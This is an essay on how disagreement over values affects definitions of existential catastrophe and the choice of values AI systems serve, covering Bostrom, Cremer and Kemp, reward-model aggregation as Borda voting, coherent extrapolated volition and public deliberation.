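The definition may not need to change. Bostrom bases his on "an ethically warranted assignment of value", meaning the value that outcomes really have, rather than on anyone's preferences. By that definition, the transhumanist, the traditionalist, or both would be wrong about which event is the catastrophe. People also disagree about which wars are just, but few conclude that "just war" needs a new definition. Bostrom compares existential risk with democracy, a concept we can apply to many cases without controversy, even though other cases require a value judgment.

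This is the right response to Anna and Clara's disagreement, since people either survive uploading or they don't. It may also be the right response to Anna and Ben's, if there are facts about what is valuable.

People have no agreed way to find out who is mistaken about values, and they may have to decide about uploading before they know. Bostrom argues that if we are unsure whether an event would be bad but sure that it would not be good, we have reason to prevent it. His example is a loss of biodiversity that would affect nobody. This advice is only partly helpful for uploading, which might be extremely good, so someone undecided between the transhumanist and the traditionalist would have reason to fear both the ban and universal uploading.

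In practice, whoever applied the definition would probably rely on their own values. Cremer and Kemp worry about this because the people who study existential risk are not typical of humanity. They are concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of their funding comes from very rich donors. Cremer and Kemp say the field's most influential work combines transhumanism with two other uncommon views, total utilitarianism (which aims to maximise total wellbeing) and strong longtermism (which gives priority to effects on the distant future in at least some decisions). They accept that an unrepresentative view can be correct, but argue that relying on one such view is risky when so much is uncertain. This seems right even if Bostrom's values turn out to be the best ones.

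### Counting only extinction and involuntary loss of control

Another option is to count an event as an existential catastrophe only if it kills all humans or takes control of the future away from them, in either case against their will. Anna and Ben would both want to prevent such events. Neither a ban that people freely supported nor universal uploading that everyone freely chose would qualify, so people could apply the definition without settling the dispute between the transhumanist and the traditionalist.

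Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer their broader definition of existential catastrophe for unusual scenarios. For everyday use, they advise people to say "extinction risk" when they mean extinction, because everyone understands the term.

A narrower definition moves the disagreement without ending it. Greaves notes that people with different values can agree on which events are existential catastrophes and disagree about how bad they are, or agree that all existential catastrophes are terrible and disagree about which events qualify. She does not think either approach is clearly better for discussion. But the first has an advantage for forecasting, because two people who mean the same event can compare their probabilities.

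The strongest objection is that Ben could no longer call what he fears most an existential catastrophe. He objects to 2200 because people freely gave up something irreplaceable. A definition that covers only involuntary losses assumes that nothing people freely choose can be an existential catastrophe. That assumption will seem neutral only to people who already think consent is what matters, such as transhumanists who emphasise individual choice. Cohen's conservatism and Catholic teaching both imply that a freely chosen loss can be a terrible one.

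Consent is also hard to establish for a whole species. People who upload their minds because all their friends and employers have done so are not exactly forced, but they might have preferred a world in which nobody could. Future generations cannot be asked. If 99% of people voted to hand all decisions to AI, the other 1% would lose control involuntarily, and the definition would have to specify whether that was enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

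It would also leave out disasters that almost everyone would include. Greaves mentions a nuclear war or pandemic after which a much smaller population lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds an advanced civilisation. These survivors might control their own affairs as much as their ancestors did. We could add such cases to the list, but then we would have to decide how poor or how few the survivors must be for a case to count, and that is again a value judgment.

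### Counting lost options

If we don't know which future is best, it makes sense not to rule any out. Bostrom argues that our understanding of value may be confused, so we should preserve and improve our ability to recognise what is valuable and to steer towards it. He imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everybody agreed on which future looked best, it could turn out to be dismally flawed.

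We could therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently removes most of humanity's options. This treats the transhumanist and the traditionalist more evenly than the other definitions do. The ban removes the digital future and universal uploading removes the biological one, so both close off something important. A world like 2200 is less worrying by this standard, provided the remaining biological humans could rebuild a larger population.

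But there is no natural way to count options. Every decision closes off countless futures, most of which nobody would miss. Cremer and Kemp point out that people who want to keep options open presumably mean morally valuable ones, since they would want to rule out a permanent dictatorship. So we have to decide which futures are valuable before we can tell whether we have lost many of them. If the traditionalist is right that the digital future is as bad as extinction, the ban removes no valuable options.

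Ord hoped to postpone such decisions. He proposed that humanity first reduce existential risk to a very low level and then spend a long period, the "Long Reflection", working out what kind of future to aim for. Cremer and Kemp reply that we cannot know whether our potential is safe until we know what it consists of. They concede that some events, such as a large asteroid strike, would remove many plausibly good options on almost any view. Work on the most widely recognised dangers therefore need not wait for the reflection. But this doesn't help with the ban, where one person wants to protect the option that the other wants to remove.

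Waiting also has harms that people judge differently. About 60 million people die every year. If uploading were available and people survived it, banning it during a century of reflection could lead to about six billion deaths. Anna would call that a disaster in its own right. If people were free to upload during the reflection, Ben could object that too few biological humans might be left at the end to make his preferred future possible. Banning uploading and allowing it would each keep some options open and close off others.

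### Naming the evaluator

Greaves accepts that an event can be an existential catastrophe relative to one person's evidence and not another's. We could make the definition relative to values too. The ban would then be an existential catastrophe by the transhumanist's values and a eucatastrophe by the traditionalist's, and both statements could be true.

Discussions of risk would be much clearer if researchers named the values behind their estimates. Cremer and Kemp prefer Bostrom's openly transhumanist definition to more abstract ones in this respect, because readers can see its values and reject them. When a researcher writes only that there is a 20% chance of losing most of the future's value, readers may not notice that the estimate depends on the researcher's values as well as on a forecast. If the researcher named those values, someone like Ben could keep the forecast and substitute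 his own.

Events that are catastrophic by almost everyone's values would also be easier to identify. An asteroid that killed everyone would reduce the transhumanist's expected value from 505 to 0 and the traditionalist's from 5 to 0. If both valued a permanent collapse into extreme poverty at 0.2, the collapse would reduce the transhumanist's expected value by nearly 100% and the traditionalist's by 96%. They could work together to prevent both events without agreeing about uploading.

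The drawback of this approach is that "existential catastrophe" would no longer be a reason for everybody to act. A nationalist who cared only about the greatness of one country could correctly call its peaceful merger with a neighbour an existential catastrophe by his values. The term is powerful because it suggests that humanity as a whole has lost something, and anyone could use that power for a private cause. Most people would also feel that this approach misdescribes their disagreement. When Ben condemns the world of 2200, he thinks that Anna should condemn it too, so he is doing more than reporting his own preferences.

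Stating who judges a future to be a catastrophe or a success is useful for reporting and comparing judgments, but it cannot settle which of two conflicting judgments a government should act on.

### Separating the study of extinction from the study of good societies

Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the subject into four fields. Extinction ethics would consider whether and why human extinction would be bad. Existential ethics would compare different kinds of society and future, and so provide grounds for deciding what counts as an existential risk. The other two fields, which are more empirical, would study what contributes to global catastrophes and what could cause human extinction.

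Under this division, a scientist could estimate the chance that an engineered virus kills everyone without having any view on uploading. The division would also keep people from confusing existential catastrophe with extinction. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six, and Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists have repeatedly presented this as the chance of extinction. Ord's figure also covers the permanent collapse of civilisation and permanent dystopias, so the chance that everyone dies must be lower.

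Cremer and Kemp want the empirical work to concern *Homo sapiens* rather than intelligent life in general. This gives a clear, if surprising, answer to the question Critch and Krueger left open. If every human uploaded and no biological humans remained, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct. Whether that was good or bad would be a question for extinction ethics, so Anna could agree that the species was extinct without agreeing that anything bad had happened.

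She might still object to the label, because "extinction" is hardly neutral in ordinary speech. A newspaper that reported a 30% chance of human extinction would alarm its readers even if most of that probability came from people choosing to upload. Researchers could avoid this by always reporting voluntary and involuntary extinction separately, but they would then have to decide which choices were truly voluntary.

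A more serious objection is that the value judgments return when somebody has to set priorities. Suppose a government can remove only one of two risks, a 1% risk of human extinction or a 5% risk of a permanent world dictatorship. Removing the extinction risk is better only if extinction would be more than five times as bad as the dictatorship, and empirical research on the two risks cannot establish that. Cremer and Kemp recognise that the fields will overlap, since people need to debate what makes a good society to judge whether a precaution is proportionate.

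The division also has no obvious place for empirical research on losses that kill nobody. Researchers could study how a dictatorship could use AI to make itself permanent, or whether people would drift into letting AI make all their decisions. These are factual questions, but neither is about extinction, and researchers who define a global catastrophe by the number of deaths would not count a peaceful drift into dependence as one. If the proposal led researchers to neglect such questions, it would replace one bias with another.

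Describing the futures before using the word "catastrophe" can reduce these problems. The 2026 survey, for instance, could have asked for separate probabilities that AI kills everyone, that AI takes control against people's will, that people willingly hand over control, and that uploads replace biological humans by choice. It could then have asked how good or bad each outcome would be compared with painless extinction. Two respondents who both answered 25% to the original question might fear different futures, and one might hope for a future that the other fears.

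## What disagreement means for choosing the values AI should serve

AI developers often say that they want to align AI with human values. That goal is clear enough when a user asks a chatbot how to poison a neighbour, because nearly everyone wants it to refuse. But it is incomplete when people want incompatible futures. Anna and Ben both have human values, so the goal doesn't settle which of their futures a system powerful enough to shape the world of 2200 should steer towards.

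*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) notes that most technical discussions of alignment describe one person directing one AI agent. With many people, somebody has to choose a rule for combining what they want, and that choice can determine which future they get.

### Three futures and five rules

In future A, humans stay biological and in charge. In future B, biological humans share a society with uploads. In future C, AI successors have replaced humanity. Suppose a population consists of three groups, which score how good or bad each future would be:

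| Group | Share | Ranking | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditionalists | 45% | A, B, C | 10 | −100 | −120 |
| Pluralists | 35% | B, A, C | 6 | 10 | −50 |
| Successionists | 20% | C, B, A | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The numbers are made up, and successionists are probably much rarer than this. But they show how reasonable rules can disagree.

People could vote for their favourite future or on each pair of futures. The Borda count gives a future two points for each first place and one for each second place, then averages the points over the population. B's average is 0.45 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.20 × 1 = 1.35. A weighted sum multiplies each group's score by the group's share of the population and adds the results, which for A gives 0.45 × 10 + 0.35 × 6 + 0.20 × 0 = 6.6. Maximin chooses the future whose lowest group score is highest.

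| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 45% | 35% | 20% | A |
| Pairwise votes won | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |
| Borda count | 1.25 | 1.35 | 0.40 | B |
| Weighted sum | 6.6 | −40.5 | −69.5 | A |
| Lowest score (maximin) | 0 | −100 | −120 | A |

B beats A by 55% to 45% in a direct vote because the successionists side with the pluralists. B also does well on the Borda count because nobody ranks it last. But rankings don't show that the traditionalists consider B almost as bad as C.

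A would still win the weighted sum if the traditionalists gave B a 4 instead of −100, because the pluralists lose only four points, and the successionists only five, by getting A rather than B.

### Comparing and reporting intensities

The weighted sum assumes that a point means the same thing to everyone, which many economists doubt. One alternative is to rescale the scores so that each group gives its worst future 0 and its best future 1. A then wins the weighted sum with 0.78, against 0.52 for B and 0.20 for C. But maximin now chooses B, because the successionists give A a 0, while the lowest score for B is the traditionalists' 0.15. A's earlier win under maximin therefore depended on the choice of scale, and the groups' preferences don't determine which scale to use.

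Some comparisons between people are possible. Almost everyone would agree that one person's broken leg is worse than another person's scratch. But that compares experiences, whereas the scores for A, B and C are largely moral judgments about worlds that nobody has lived in. If we give Ben's horror more weight because it is strong, we should give a fanatic's stronger horror even more weight.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, warned about a related problem. People have preferences about how others behave, including in their private sexual lives, and an AI system that automatically counted these preferences could restrict those others' freedom. Anna could say that Ben's objection to her uploading is a preference of this kind. Ben could reply that he also has to live in the society that uploading creates, so his objection is partly about his own life. Both points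 seem right, so an AI system would have to separate the part of his objection about Anna's life from the part about his own before weighing them.

People also have a reason to exaggerate. If the successionists multiplied all their scores by 40, C would win the weighted sum with 8.5, ahead of A with 6.6 and B with −1.5, even though 80% of the population ranks C last. Giving everyone the same limited number of points would prevent this, but then people who have far more at stake than others couldn't honestly report it.

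### The vote hidden in training

Developers already combine conflicting judgments when they train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses and choose the one they prefer. A reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each response a score, and developers then train the AI system to produce responses with high scores. The standard model assumes that the probability of someone preferring response *y* to response *z* is

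σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*))

where *r* is a response's score and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as the difference grows. This treats disagreement as random error about a single shared scale.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when the comparisons come from people with different preferences, the scores rank responses by Borda count, or average win rate against other responses. The best-fitting scores make each response's predicted average win rate match its real one. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by real win rate. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give any response any score.

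Suppose people from the three groups compared answers about which future humanity should aim for. An answer recommending B would win 55% of comparisons with A and 80% with C, an average of 67.5%. A would average 62.5% and C 20%. The reward model would therefore rank B first, as a Borda count would, though nobody had decided to use that method. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls the training objective "a hidden ballot box".

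Training an AI on many users' combined preferences can harm a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so it learns to mention the grants less often. The majority benefits slightly, while some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

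In the three-futures example, 45% of people regard the Borda winner as a disaster, although *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to. More comparisons of the same kind would not reveal this because, as the paper shows, populations with very different strengths of preference can produce identical data.

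Training can also turn a nearly even split among people into an almost uniform answer from the AI system. Fitting the standard model to the three groups' choices gives B a score only about 0.15 higher than A's. If the system was originally equally likely to recommend either, weak training would make it recommend B about 1.2 times as often as A, but training 20 times as strong would make it recommend B about 21 times as often.

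Another well-known fault of the Borda count is that its result depends on which options are on the list. Suppose someone adds a slightly different version of A, which everyone ranks just below the original. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, A now scores 2.25 and B 1.90, so A wins. This could easily happen in training, because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that are very similar to others, but developers still have to decide how similar is too similar.

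People can also manipulate the count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the traditionalists pretended to prefer C to B, B's score would fall to 0.90 and A would win. But if the pluralists responded by pretending to prefer C to A, A and B would tie at 0.90, and C, the human replacement that both groups dread, would win with 1.20.

Real reward models don't follow the Borda count exactly. They have to score millions of responses with one set of parameters, and Halpern and colleagues report that this can make them rank one response below another even when everyone prefers the first. Some developers replace each set of comparisons with the majority's choice. This ranks responses by how many pairwise votes they win, and it would still choose B. Others train AI systems on a written list of principles, but someone has to choose the principles and decide what happens when they conflict.

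### Keeping the disagreement visible

Researchers have proposed several ways to stop training from hiding disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues give each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one. They tested this on data in which half the comparisons rewarded helpful answers and half harmless ones. On prompts that try to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. When the researchers judged each answer by the low end of its range, this fell to 13%, while accuracy at recognising helpful answers dropped only from 68% to 66%. Judging a future by the low end of its range of scores would resemble maximin.

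Another approach is to ask better questions. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) criticises methods that assume everyone has the same preferences and only ask people to compare two responses. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per person cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between people with strong opposing preferences, but two comparisons per person can, under fairly mild assumptions.

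Researchers working on "pluralistic alignment" try to represent several points of view at once. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) catalogues methods ranging from collaboration between several language models to techniques from group decision-making. A system might learn a separate reward model for each group and then show users several answers, give each user the answer that fits their values, or pick a group's answer at random.

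These methods work well for conversations, because Anna and Ben can receive different answers to the same question, but they can't both get the world they want. Picking at random is especially unsuitable for futures. If an AI system chose A, B or C with probabilities of 45%, 35% and 20%, the successionists would have a one in five chance of getting their way, and nobody could reverse the result. Pluralistic alignment makes it easier to see what people disagree about, but a shared future still requires a decision.

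### Extrapolating what people would want

Perhaps people would disagree less if they understood more. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had spent longer growing up together. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is to get box B.

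This is an attractive way to deal with Clara, who rejects uploading because she thinks it kills people. If it does, Anna would want to know, and if it doesn't, Clara might change her mind. It is less clear how the method would help with Anna and Ben, who already agree on the facts.

Yudkowsky wrote that a strong and settled wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused wish of 60%. He also wanted preventing something to require less agreement than bringing it about. If the traditionalists' extrapolated selves still hated B and C, this rule would probably block both, which would be cautious but would also give the traditionalists their first choice. Yudkowsky later decided that such rules might not belong in the first version of the system, since they could make its initial design too hard to change.

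He also planned for the possibility that people's wishes don't converge. The AI system should leave options open where the future depends on decisions humanity has not yet made. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should ask a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing, so that everyone can see the attempt has failed.

The entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* on Arbital, a website that explained alignment research, adds that the AI system should act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and ignore the areas where they don't. For example, it should stop a rogue AI from turning people into paperclips but not interfere with pizza toppings. Leaving people alone is sensible for pizza toppings, but if the AI system did the same for uploading, people who wanted to upload would do so, and B would come about by default. Ben could fairly complain that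 the AI system had decided the question against him by doing nothing.

Moral reflection may not lead people to the same values. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, compares such reflection to walking. People who have each walked ten metres from the same spot are still close together, but they may be far apart after 100 miles. Much of today's agreement concerns things like health, which are useful for almost any purpose, and it could break down once technology lets people pursue their ultimate goals directly. Even two people who wanted to maximise happiness could disagree about which experiences are best.

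If moral facts exist, everyone could in principle discover them. But Forethought warns that people might find the truth so alien that they would not want to act on it. The opening post of *CEV*, an online discussion of the proposal, argued that people's wishes become harder to reconcile the further they are extrapolated. Another commenter replied that it would be better to combine people's present wishes first and extrapolate afterwards. That would make agreement easier to find but would build today's factual mistakes into the starting point.

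Other critics reject the goal itself. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) objects to treating an idealised agreement as a truer version of people's values than the messy ones they express, and pictures society as a patchwork quilt instead. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) holds that morality belongs to particular cultures. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. These criticisms are plausible, but a society of communities with different values still needs a rule for what happens when those values conflict.

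Even if extrapolation worked, the question of whose wishes to extrapolate would remain. Yudkowsky would start with the people alive today and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees. Successionists could object that this excludes the AI successors whose lives are at stake. But if digital minds were included, an upload who made a million copies of herself could claim a million votes.

The second is that protecting strong minorities can empower malicious ones. Arbital discusses a procedure in which groups bargain, and a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if they fail to agree. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, the other 99% would create heaven, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The expected value of failing to agree is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. The 1% could therefore demand almost anything in return for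 agreeing. Yudkowsky concluded that this was reason enough not to use random dictatorship as the fallback.

### Fair principles instead of shared values

Gabriel thinks the task is to find principles that people with different values could accept as fair. Even someone who had discovered the true morality could not expect to persuade everyone by evidence and argument, and building that morality into powerful AI could be a form of domination. He considers three routes to fair principles: an existing overlap between people's moral views, a hypothetical agreement, and voting or other ways of combining opinions.

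Human rights are the most promising area of overlap. Christians, Confucians and secular liberals can all support them for different reasons. Human rights would clearly rule out killing people or uploading them by force, so they would exclude the most violent routes to B and C. But they don't settle whether a world that everyone chose freely should contain uploads, or whether a digital mind has a right to life.

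Published codes of AI ethics are less helpful. Gabriel cites a review of 84 such documents, which found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. The largest share came from companies, and few came from Africa or Latin America. Words like "fairness" also meant different things in different documents, so a successionist and a traditionalist could both sign such a code.

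*Position* (2026) proposes a fixed minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness, and allows values to differ beyond that. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with an accurate and honest assistant, so people might accept this minimum without agreeing on a goal. For the same reason, the minimum doesn't help them choose between A, B and C.

Gabriel bases a hypothetical agreement on the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their position in society. If they knew the shares and scores in the example, they would choose A whether they tried to maximise their expected score or cared only about the worst-off group. Gabriel also thinks, somewhat tentatively, that they would want opportunities for human control, which counts against C.

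But the result depends on who is behind the veil. If future digital minds were there too, and C would contain a thousand times as many happy beings as A, anyone who wanted the best chance of a happy life would choose C. Gabriel asks whether future people and other sentient beings should count, but a fair procedure cannot settle that, because it needs a list of participants before it can start.

### Asking the public

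Developers could also ask people directly, and a few experiments have tested this. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The researchers found two main opinion groups and kept the principles both supported. A model trained on those principles showed less bias across nine social categories than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and it did about as well on language and mathematics.

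Google DeepMind's "Habermas machine" helps small groups deliberate by drafting a statement of their shared view, collecting members' criticism and revising the draft. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom, published in 2024, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

So public input can improve a chatbot, and deliberation can narrow disagreement about ordinary policies. But both projects look for common ground, and a method that keeps only what both sides support would discard any principle that favours A over C or C over A. There is also no midpoint between humanity continuing and humanity being replaced for a group to settle on, as there is between two tax rates. No published deliberation seems to have included futures like A, B and C.

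Deliberation would still be worth trying, because it could reveal which objections depend on factual beliefs and which conditions would reassure people. Organisers would need to include communities with very different ideas about minds. Zarinah Agnew, the research director of the Collective Intelligence Project, reports that 36% of about 1,000 participants in its international dialogues had felt that an AI system seemed genuinely conscious or understanding. People in Arabic-speaking regions firmly rejected the idea of AI consciousness, while people in southern Europe were more open to it. Two assemblies, one drawn from each region, could easily reach different conclusions about whether digital minds deserve a say.

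Agnew's team also uses the dialogues to test how well language models predict how particular groups would answer. If the predictions were accurate, an AI system could consult simulated citizens thousands of times a day. But simulated respondents have tended to exaggerate differences between groups, and they would be a poor substitute for people who might change their minds after talking to one another.

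### Letting communities live in different futures

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) points out that describing the options in more detail can reveal one that is better by every value involved. A, B and C all assume a single future for everybody, but people could divide the space. Forethought suggests that one group could turn the Milky Way into a paradise by common-sense standards, while another used all the other reachable galaxies to maximise total wellbeing. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted.

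In the three-futures example, suppose the traditionalists keep Earth, the pluralists settle the solar system's other planets and the successionists leave for distant stars. If people care only about their own community, every group scores 10. The weighted sum is then 10, compared with 6.6 for A, and no group would prefer any of the original futures. A participant in the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* saw room for a similar compromise between people who want the future to remain recognisably human and people who want a worthy successor.

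However, this result is fragile. If the existence of uploads and AI successors elsewhere lowered the traditionalists' score by more than about 7.6 points, A would win the weighted sum again. That is only 7% of the 110 points they lose in moving from A to B, so even a mild concern about what happens on other planets could reverse the result.

Separating communities does not settle whether uploading kills people. If Clara is right, people on the neighbouring planet are persuading their children to die, and few people regard mass death abroad as a private matter. Separation also does not settle how to treat digital minds. If one community created millions of them and made them suffer, others would have good reason to intervene, but the community might reply that its machines feel nothing.

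Children are another difficulty, because they don't choose the community they are born into. A right to leave would help, but it would affect some communities more than others. For example, biological humans might be able to upload but not to reverse it. If a tenth of each generation left Earth for the pluralists' planets and nobody returned, and births otherwise replaced deaths, Earth's population would fall to about 12% of its original size after 20 generations. Ben might see this as a slow version of what he feared, though it would be hard to prevent without stopping people from leaving.

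The communities would also need protection from one another. A planet of biological humans could hardly defend itself against superintelligent neighbours. Forethought expects that superintelligence could make agreements unbreakable, but it also warns about threats. Someone who knows that Ben cares about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless he makes concessions. Preventing this would require an authority stronger than any community, and somebody would have to choose its values. This should be easier than choosing a future for everyone, since the authority would only have to enforce borders, the right to leave and a ban on cruelty, but a mistake in its design could be permanent.

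### Why delay is not neutral

If no rule is clearly right, it seems wise to wait. A could later turn into B or C, but nobody could turn C back into A, and B could be reversed only while enough biological humans remained. Waiting also gives people time to learn. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* supports treating one's options and values as provisional, because reflection can resolve some apparent conflicts before anyone has to make a sacrifice.

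The effect of learning more depends on the rule people then use to choose. Suppose new evidence convinces some traditionalists that people survive uploading, and they adopt the pluralists' scores. If the traditionalists' share fell from 45% to below 40%, B would win on first choices. But B would win the weighted sum only if fewer than 4% of the population remained traditionalists, so under that rule a delay would change the result only if it persuaded nearly all of them.

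During the delay, everyone would live in A, the traditionalists' first choice. For anyone who died before it ended, the delay would be as final as a ban. Anna could reasonably see a call for more reflection as a polite way of deciding against her. Successionists would lose less if they care mainly about the very distant future, provided the delay did end.

A long wait could also change people's values for reasons unrelated to good arguments. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Whoever controlled schools, the media or AI advisers during a delay could influence the eventual verdict in a similar way. Someone would also need enough power to stop every company and country from building successors, and that would be enough power to make the temporary arrangement permanent.

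Going ahead is no more neutral, since the first group able to create uploads or AI successors would then decide for everyone else. A fairer delay would end on a fixed date unless people voted to renew it, and would have a published list of questions to investigate. It could also apply only to irreversible steps. Small numbers of volunteers might be allowed to upload, for example, while replacing humanity remained forbidden. This would still favour some values over others, since Ben would have to tolerate some uploads and the successionists would have to wait, but less than a permanent ban or unrestricted development would.

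### Who decides in practice

A small number of developers now decide whose feedback to collect, how to combine it and which principles to write down. Traditionalists, pluralists and successionists have not met to choose a rule together. Yudkowsky insisted that programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, but he recognised that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", so programmers cannot avoid influencing the result.

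Their personal views therefore matter out of proportion to their numbers. In Qureshi's 2026 interview, the writer Jasmine Sun recalled a conversation with someone in AI whose main worry was that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge after superintelligence arrived. Another influential person told her he was more interested in what AIs will do with each other in a thousand years than in what happens to humans next year. Sun did not think such views were common in AI companies. But a few people with the right access could choose a training objective that nobody outside the company examined.

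Even developers who don't want to replace humanity are unrepresentative of the public. AI researchers are more likely than the American public to want AI systems with subjective experience, and Sun says that many in San Francisco are excited about a future of endless leisure, which most Americans don't want. Developers who consulted only their colleagues could easily mistake a local consensus for human values.

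People in the Collective Intelligence Project's dialogues trusted AI chatbots more than the companies that make them, and Agnew reports that chatbots were also trusted more than faith and community leaders. It is odd to trust a chatbot more than the company that chose its values. People may be judging chatbots by how useful and polite they are, which is little guide to how a more powerful system from the same company would shape the future.

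Outsiders have few ways to object. Sun compares the present with the automation of factories in the twentieth century, when unions could bargain over how companies introduced machines. Most office workers today have no such representation, and she thinks people protest against data centres partly because they have no other way to influence what happens. Governments could give them a better way by requiring developers to publish whose judgments they collect, how they combine them and what they do when groups disagree. Then someone like Ben could at least find out which rule developers had used to count his objection and how much weight they had given it.
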